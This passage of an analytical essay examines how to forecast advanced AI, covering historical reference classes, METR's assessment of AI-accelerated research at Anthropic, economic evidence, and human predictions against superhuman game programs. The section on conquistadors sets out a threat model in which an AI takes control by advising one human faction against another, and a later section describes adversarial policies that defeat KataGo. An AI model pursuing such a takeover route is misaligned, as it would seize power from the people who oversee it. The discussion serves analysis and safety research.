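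| | Forecaster who favors electrification | Forecaster who favors growth transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on electrification (18 years) | 60% | 20% |
| Weight on growth transitions (12 weeks) | 10% | 70% |
| Weight on failed prophecies (23 years) | 30% | 10% |
| Median doubling time | 18 years | 12 weeks |
| Average of the doubling times | 17.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Average of the growth speeds, as a doubling time | 2.1 years | 17 weeks |

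The two forecasters agree on every historical figure, but their medians differ by a factor of 78. The first gives a 10 percent chance that output will double within a year, and the second 70 percent. These probabilities are the weights they put on growth transitions, so the mixing adds no information about how likely that doubling is.

Averaging doublings per year instead of years per doubling lowers the first forecaster's answer from 17.7 years to 2.1, because a small chance of extremely fast growth then dominates the average. None of the three precedents gives a figure near 2.1 years or the second forecaster's 6.1.

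The diner can learn good weights, because each meal shows whether the friend has good taste. Election forecasters can check how well each kind of poll did last time. Nobody has seen how well any of these comparisons works for human-level AI, so the weights come from intuition. Kokotajlo also warns that forecasting tournaments don't support adding up methods this way. The exercise is still useful in practice, because someone who puts even 10 percent on a doubling within weeks has reason to prepare for it, whatever their median.

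### The nuclear comparison

Researchers who write about governing AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Some study the first years after physicists discovered fission, and others study the strategies of rival powers, international agreements or the safety rules for reactors.

Several of the lessons are warnings. In the 1930s the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later got through the Manhattan Project's security. Toby Ord concludes that an AI developer can't put off safety work until the last moment and rely on secrecy to keep rivals behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear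 work. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance.

The nuclear comparison fails in some important ways. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and fairly easy to detect, but anyone can copy software. Some proposals would therefore control advanced chips as treaties control uranium. But chips give off no radiation, and nothing in nuclear history resembles releasing a finished model for others to download. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programs. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that the bomb was dangerous, while experts still disagree about AI's dangers.

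Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the cases aren't very similar. It gives people a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously. Even finding that nuclear-style inspections would not work on software is a lesson. This is a convincing defense of the comparison in policy work, but none of these uses is a forecast. The review also covers only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it can't show how often researchers looked for lessons and found none.

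Nuclear weapons give a forecaster only one case, which is the main problem with using them as a comparison. No country has used one in war since 1945. Suppose the theory that deterrence is dependable implied a 95 percent chance of that outcome, and the theory that the world was lucky implied a 50 percent chance. Someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should now give the first about a 66 percent chance of being right. The record since 1945 is therefore only weak evidence that deterrence was dependable.

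In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually brought them under control through new norms and institutions. One is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which he says evolving states and markets absorbed. But the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it, so whether an upheaval proved governable depends partly on which society's history we consider.

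### Conquest and displaced species

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo uses the same conquests as a precedent for AI taking control. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, when the Aztec capital alone had more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor at their first meeting. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque captured enough ports to give Portugal a commanding position in the Indian Ocean trade, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

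Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque all had better weapons than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought other Europeans along the way. Kokotajlo thinks experience and diplomacy made the difference. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. By analogy, an AI could take control without an army of robots by advising one human faction against another and ending up in charge of the winners.

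Matthew Barnett, later a founder of Mechanize, objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases accounted for most of the Europeans' success in the Americas. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people already had immunity to those diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He originally included a caveat that such conquests may need a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

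Kokotajlo also anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He argued that three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. But he found Afonso by looking for a third success to go with the first two, and that search would not have turned up failures like that of Pánfilo de Narváez. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Estimating a base rate would require a list of every expedition that tried to conquer a larger society. Kokotajlo himself says that his cases prove nothing about AI.

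People also compare advanced AI to a new species. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' spread across Europe, and the survival of gorillas now depends more on human decisions than on their own behavior. These examples show that a more capable species can end another's control of its surroundings without hating it or intending to.

The cases of one species displacing another are also a selective sample. We think of Neanderthals because they vanished, and not of the rats and crows that do well in our cities. A species can displace others without being more intelligent, as the brown tree snake did when it wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds. Species compete by breeding and by taking food or territory, whereas today's AI systems run on equipment that people own and can disconnect. The comparison would be closer if AI systems came to maintain and copy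 themselves, but a forecaster would need reasons from outside these cases to predict that.

Both comparisons also assume a motive. Cortés came to Mexico to conquer, and the humans who replaced the Neanderthals were products of natural selection, which favors animals that leave more offspring. People disagree about whether an AI would seek control, and these two cases can't settle that question.

### Forecasts that make a future seem settled

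Unlike a student's finishing date, the future of AI might depend on which reference class forecasters pick. Fisher and Severini (2025), scholars of government at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in transformative AI reinforces itself. If governments and companies are sure that someone will build it, each wants to be first, and their race makes it more likely to be built.

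They trace this certainty to a long habit of fitting one curve to all of history. The historian Henry Adams took the rate at which coal output doubled, applied it to human thought, and in 1909 expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's curve runs from the Big Bang to a singularity in the 2040s. Skeptics also rely on curves. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, expects growth to follow an S-shape that levels off. In 2005 he suggested that internet use would settle at around 72 percent of people, but it has since passed 90 percent in the United States.

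Surveys can contain the same hidden assumptions. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on polls of experts, but about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized. People who attend a conference on human-level AI probably already think it is worth discussing.

Fisher and Severini don't measure how much this belief speeds up the work. A forecast that helps to bring itself about can also still be correct. They say that a forecaster who expects human-level AI must show that technology will keep growing exponentially, which asks too much, since slower progress could get there too. But their argument is a good reason for care with the nuclear comparison, because an official who becomes convinced that AI is an arms race may start one.

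### Testing a precedent

Muehlhauser illustrates the need for shared causes with the example of processor speed. Single processors had kept getting faster for decades, through several changes of hardware, so the outside view was that they would continue to. The trend broke around 2004 because engineers could not reduce the energy per operation as quickly as they increased the number of operations, and the chips got too hot. A researcher who later reviewed the industry's planning documents found that the industry had identified the problem years ahead, with good timing. But he found nobody who had said outright that the trend would end, and the speed targets in the documents stayed far too high. Experts who knew the mechanism could see where the trend was likely to break, but even they did not fully act on that knowledge.

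Makrehchi suggests some signs that the old causes have stopped operating, such as AI systems improving their own training without human oversight, or an end to shortages of computing power and data. A third sign he proposes, that simple trends stop predicting how well AI performs, is less reliable. The feedback loop in the growth models accelerates along a smooth curve, so the trends could keep predicting performance long after an explosion has begun.

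The forecaster also has to define the outcome in advance, because "a small group took over" fits Cortés but could also fit a palace coup or a corporate merger. A usable definition would specify how small the group was, what it controlled afterwards and how long the takeover took. The forecaster then has to count every case that meets the starting conditions, including failed expeditions such as Narváez's and forgotten inventions that enthusiasts once compared to electricity.

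A pattern shared by several dissimilar precedents is better evidence than a close match with one. Past growth transitions and electrification imply very different doubling times for the economy, but in both, a new method of production existed for a long time before it changed total output. That supports expecting some delay between human-level AI and its effect on world output, although people had to adopt the new methods in both cases, and AI might adopt them faster. The precedents do not agree on a similar delay before a loss of control, since the Aztec capital fell a little over two years after Cortés landed.

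## Whether AI research by AI is removing the limits seen in the past

Once AI takes over part of AI research, the weak-link model predicts that faster AI will raise research output and economic growth only slowly, because people still have to do the remaining steps. The feedback model predicts that progress will keep speeding up.

A single jump in the pace of research could be a one-time gain or the start of a feedback loop. Suppose half the hours in a research project go to tasks only people can do, and AI cuts the other half to almost nothing. The project then takes half as long, but further improvements in the AI barely help. In a feedback loop, the pace would keep rising, from double the original to triple and then quadruple. So forecasters need to know whether AI caused the speedup and whether the pace is still rising.

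### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need for it, which METR measures or estimates. Most of the tasks are in software. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and half of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is eight hours, but someone who needs it to succeed 80 percent of the time can only give it tasks of up to an hour.

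In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In a January update, METR (2026) described the original trend, from 2019 to 2025, as a doubling about every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth in a year.

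Some of this acceleration began in 2024 for reasons other than a feedback loop, though such a loop would have the same effect. Epoch AI dates a 40 percent speed-up in time horizons to October of that year. It also finds a 90 percent speed-up in April 2024 in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI found were improving two to three times as fast as other models. Over the same months, developers began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. People devised these methods, so progress can nearly double in speed without AI doing the research.

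The measurements also get less certain as tasks get longer. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Making a task ten times longer for people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. This makes going from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The small difference in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes could have exaggerated earlier progress, but the best models had passed that range by March 2025, so it can't explain the growth since then.

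A bigger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, and developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on such tasks. Models' judgment has improved less. They failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

Data on ordinary work inside AI companies gives much shorter time horizons than benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, the benchmark extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate was about 12 minutes.

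Some of that gap may come from tasks nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. The long horizons were also converted from a benchmark index rather than measured directly. Even so, a gap this large is strong evidence that a time horizon of 27 hours does not mean a company can hand over three days of normal work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about research comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined the company's work for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified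 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends on the method:

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
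| Same index, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The comparison period began only a month before the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so if METR is right, the new acceleration was in addition to the one that accompanied reasoning models.

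*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check these judgments because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

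The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's independence. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its work, although companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny notes that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

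Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace, which is roughly what weak links would produce. The acceleration becomes clear only when one adds the scores of models that Anthropic has not released.

Anthropic has been more cautious than METR about what has already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. In a securities filing in the first week of November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In the amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, but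 based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra estimates the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted report.

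AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole speed-up. If software accounts for a share s of ordinary progress, it has to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before for the total pace to double. That is 3 times as fast if s is one-half and 2.5 times as fast if s is two-thirds.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments have equal weight in research effort, labor must rise by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is 10 times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

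That agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the method can give anything from 4 to 27 times depending on the weights, and the staff's figure is an impression rather than a measurement. If experiments have a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, labor has to rise by the cube of the software speed-up, or 8 to 27 times.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He thinks a doubling rules out the strictest claims that scarce computing power limits progress, because additional labor evidently helped. A shortage could still slow progress later, and some new methods may work only in training runs much larger than today's.

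Whether the doubling rules out those strict claims depends on how accurate METR's estimate is. In one strict version, where σ is one-half and labor and experiments have equal weight, unlimited labor can at most double the speed of software progress. METR's central estimate implies that software progress sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, or 2.2 to 2.6 if AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration. Both ranges are above that limit. But METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, which implies a software speed-up of only 1.45 to 1.6, below the limit.

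### Google's steady trend

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

AI already wrote most of Google's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

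AI could write most of a company's code without speeding up research very much. In a post giving a personal view, METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers the possibility that easier coding lets a company test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. A reader's comment on the post supposes that researchers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and that progress always needs code and other work in the same proportion. Then even if coding took no time, the useful amount of code could only double. If a company writes far more than twice as much code, either code is replacing other kinds of work or much of the extra code adds little.

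Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later gave AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort just to stay on its old trend. AI could supply much of that effort and be a major factor in each new model while the overall pace stays the same. Google also released more models between the October report and the interview, so AI's contribution may have grown. An executive promoting new products also has less reason to be careful than someone writing a safety report.

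Anthropic's and Google's accounts are harder to reconcile. METR measured scores on well-specified tasks, while Google judged the whole research process, including parts where people still decide what to try. The companies could also differ in how much they use AI or how good their internal models are. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than its rivals, but also with Anthropic's index overstating the change. The second possibility can't be ruled out without the redacted evidence.

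### Output and jobs

So far, the economy shows much more spending on AI than benefit from using it. Economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers has raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. The effect is small because companies spend most of the money on imports, which add to other countries' output. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

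Studies of employment give mixed results. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen.

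Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). AI can't easily explain that part of the decline.

None of this is much evidence against a feedback loop in AI research, because people who expect one think that AI companies will speed up before the rest of the economy does. The figures do fit the weak-link view of the wider economy, in which AI can replace some junior work without raising total output much.

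### What AI companies' spending implies

Investment can show what companies expect before any gains appear in the statistics. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026, and the paper estimates $1,090 billion for 2027.

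The paper works backward from this spending to the productivity that would justify it. Output in the AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is capital, such as data centers, z is productivity and α is capital's share of income. One more unit of capital adds α(z/K)^(1−α) to output. A company that maximizes profit keeps investing until this return only just covers the cost of capital. If that cost stays the same, the ratio z/K also has to stay the same, so a company that expects productivity to double will want twice as much capital. By this reasoning, the spending expected for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

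Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two further years. If the AI sector starts at about 3.1 percent of the economy, simple addition reproduces the range in the paper's abstract, from 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030. The table's last column instead applies the weak-link formula, with σ at one-half, to the same increases in AI output.

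| Further jumps | Chance | AI productivity | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of the economy | Extra output with weak links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| One | 50% | 7.3 times | about 20% | about 19% | 2.7% |
| Two | 25% | 20 times | 58% | 39% | 3% |

The paper is inconsistent about the highest case, which its introduction puts at about 40 points instead of 58. Adding the sectors rather than treating both as essential makes a far larger difference. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI-driven growth could stall if the rest of the economy can't keep up, but they model this only as uncertainty about whether more jumps will come. They also contrast their results with Daron Acemoglu's estimate, built up from individual tasks, that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years.

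The spending is still some evidence that weak links are not very strong. If AI output were worth little without more of everything else, its price would collapse as supply grew, and companies would have less reason to build so much. But this reasoning assumes managers can judge future demand and invest only where they expect to at least break even. They may instead be spending because they fear losing to a rival. Telecommunications investment reached about 1.5 percent of US output in the late 1990s, and much of it lost money. The AI total for 2026 is equivalent to about 2.4 percent of US output.

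### Observations that would favor each view

A second assessment of Anthropic, using the same measure a year later, would be more informative than the first. If the pace had risen to three or four times the old pace without faster growth in computing power, the increase would be hard to explain without a feedback loop. If the pace were still about double, weak links would be a likely reason, although the loop might also be just strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

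Hard-to-check tasks matter because people could still be choosing research directions long after AI has taken over the coding. METR can keep asking models to design evaluations and see when its staff start using the results. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". If AI regularly made such contributions, that would be strong evidence that a weak link was disappearing.

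Companies could also publish how many hours of human work each research project still needs. Google's figure of 88 percent counts code changes that involved a person, whether that person spent ten seconds on a correction or a day on a redesign. Only the human hours determine how much faster the project could go. If those hours halved each year, research could keep accelerating even if a person still took part in every change.

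In the wider economy, the most useful figures would come from industries such as health care and construction, where software is a small part of the work. Total output is less useful because building a data center raises it whether or not the AI earns the money back. Jones and Tonetti's simulations project growth in 2030 of a little above 2 percent if past automation continues and just over 6 percent if the whole economy becomes like the computer industry. Growth near the lower figure would support the weak-link view, but AI research could still be speeding up inside a few companies.

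## What people could predict about systems that already outperform them

Machines already outperform people at chess and Go, and in 2026 AI systems settled mathematical questions that experts had failed to answer for decades. In these fields we can compare what people expected a stronger system to do with what it did. Everyone knows that a good chess program will beat a person in an even game, so we can test predictions better with contests in which the program starts with fewer pieces or faces an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

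### Chess with a piece missing

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself. Since 2024, its developers have arranged games against people "at odds", in which Leela starts without a knight, a rook or its queen. A strong program could easily win from the human side, so Leela depends on its opponents' mistakes to win.

In the table, a time of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move, and the numbers after some opponents are ratings.

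| Missing piece | Opponent | Time for the human | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | 3+2 | 1, 1, 4 | 25% |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 3+2 | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin (2473), January 2025 | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters (average 2714), 2025 | mostly 3+2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
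| Rook | Players in Jerusalem (average 2166), November 2025 | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Queen, for the human's knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700), 2026 | 3+1 | 14 points to 20 | 41% |

Navara and Liang are elite grandmasters with almost identical ratings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Between their matches against Leela, the developers trained a neural network specifically for odds games. Leela's score rose from 25 percent in the first match to 80 percent in the second. By the usual rating formula, that is a gain of about 430 points in nine months, though the estimate is based on only 16 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Lenderman had five times as long per game and did no better than Liang.

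Having an hour to think made much more difference. Benjamin, a former US champion who had advised the Deep Blue team, won his match by one point. Shortly afterwards Fabiano Caruana, one of the best players in the world, scored half a point in nine games played at three minutes plus two seconds per move.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) quantifies the effect of giving human players more time. Leela scored 71 percent against players with an average rating of 2166, which is the expected score for a player rated 155 points higher, at 2321. Its 75 percent score in fast games against top grandmasters corresponds to a rating of 2909. Leela started without a rook and moved at blitz speed in both cases, so giving the humans 90 minutes lowered its effective strength by almost 600 points. The true figure may be somewhat smaller, because many of the Jerusalem players were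 teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

Leela wins these games by keeping the position complicated until the human overlooks something. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it after starting a rook ahead played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by the playing site, and some people lost with over 90 percent. Humans won their five games by simplifying into an endgame where the extra material was enough.

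The chess program Leela does worse at odds, where it starts without a piece, if it searches further ahead. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, explains why in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). A deep search finds the opponent's best reply to everything, so every move looks lost and Leela picks the one that would hold out longest against another machine. A shallower search leaves in moves that a perfect opponent would refute but a person probably won't. Kaufman's team therefore limited Leela to about 20,000 positions per move when it played without a knight, and 800 when it played without a queen. When Benjamin did well on the first day, they raised the knight-odds limit to 30,000 because a player with an hour to think sees more. Beating people from a losing position evidently requires a good estimate of what they will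 miss, which is a different skill from finding the best move.

People also get better at playing against a stronger system with practice, but only if they get more than one attempt. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to outscore Leela when it gave up its queen for a knight. After 300 games Leela had over 86 percent of the points, and Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, but Xiong won 20–14 after losing on his first day. He said that earlier games against the queen-odds program had helped.

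Chess experts could predict who would win an even game against a program, but they were badly wrong about how large a handicap would make the game fair. For decades, it seemed obvious that a master given an extra rook would win a slow game. Hikaru Nakamura, among the world's best at fast chess, lost 14–2 to the program Leela when it started without a knight, and then 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he had expected the larger handicap to matter more. He now estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would be even with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. He can make these estimates because the programs had played more than a million games by December 2025. The theory that a stronger player can overcome a handicap was correct, but it took the record of these games to show how large that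 handicap could be.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than professionals would normally consider at that stage. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, but it turned out to be very strong.

Commentators who thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake were judging it by human standards, the only ones they had. Someone with enough confidence in AlphaGo could have taken the same surprise as a bad sign for Lee Sedol, just as an amateur could have taken a strange move by Deep Blue as a bad sign for its opponent. But in 2016 that confidence was hard to justify in advance, because the match was the first serious evidence of how good AlphaGo was against a player of Lee's class.

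### A weak strategy that beats a superhuman program

Six years later, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to beat programs much stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes their attack on KataGo, the best Go program available to the public. They trained an opponent by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly and predict the replies with KataGo's own network. This gets around Vinge's Principle because the attacker didn't have to guess what a stronger player would do.

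The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game before its territory counted under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. The researchers blocked this attack and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. This attack won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

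The attacker was otherwise terrible at Go. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ratings can't represent this cycle. If KataGo is rated 1,000 points above an amateur, the amateur's expected score against it is about 0.3 percent. The attacker is worse than the amateur, so its expected score would be even lower, but it scored 97 percent against KataGo.

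Human experts then learned the ring strategy and beat several superhuman programs with no computer helping them during the game.

This flaw looks easy to fix because a beginner can learn to avoid the trap. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs and trained new attackers against each.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate against a fast search | New attacker's win rate against 65,536 positions per move |
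|---|---|---|
| KataGo trains on handmade examples of the trap | 91% (512 positions) | 56% |
| KataGo and an attacker train against each other for nine rounds | 81% (512 positions) | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | not given | 78% |

The entries in a row can come from different attackers. The 91 percent, for example, comes from one that found an entirely new trick, in which KataGo gives up two stones for nothing. The attacker with 81 percent won only 4 percent of its games once KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move.

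Training on examples of the original attack stopped it completely, and the repairs generally made new attacks harder to find or less likely to win. But each repaired program still lost to some variation on the ring, including variations that look almost the same as the original to a person. Tseng and colleagues conclude that if robustness is this hard in Go, where the rules are fixed and the programs are far better than people, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings.

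"Stronger" in these cases means stronger against the usual range of opponents. People can confidently predict that such a system will beat its next ordinary opponent, but much less confidently that it will beat one who has searched for a flaw. This offers people only limited comfort, because the attackers needed a copy of the Go program KataGo that they could play as often as they liked, and KataGo never learned from its defeats. A system that detected it was losing and changed its play might lose to the same trick only once or twice.

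### Whether people can learn a machine's ideas

Move 37 showed that people could appreciate a superhuman idea after seeing it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could also learn to use such ideas. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess without studying human games.

The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had rejected. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that consistently separated the two, and treated each one as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if positions that exemplified it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero play better, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The first test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

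Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no verbal explanation, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

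In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move led Black to weaken the king's position, so a few moves later White could sacrifice the queen and come out better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

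This is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues say that a study of four people is a proof of concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. An ordinary calculation from results this uneven gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The players may also have learned only to expect strange answers. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out. The researchers used one for their AI students but not for the grandmasters.

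Schut and colleagues selected ideas that a weaker player could learn, so their experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not what fraction they can learn. They also found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common, which means the grandmasters could apply concepts that nobody had managed to define.

### Mathematical answers that experts did not expect

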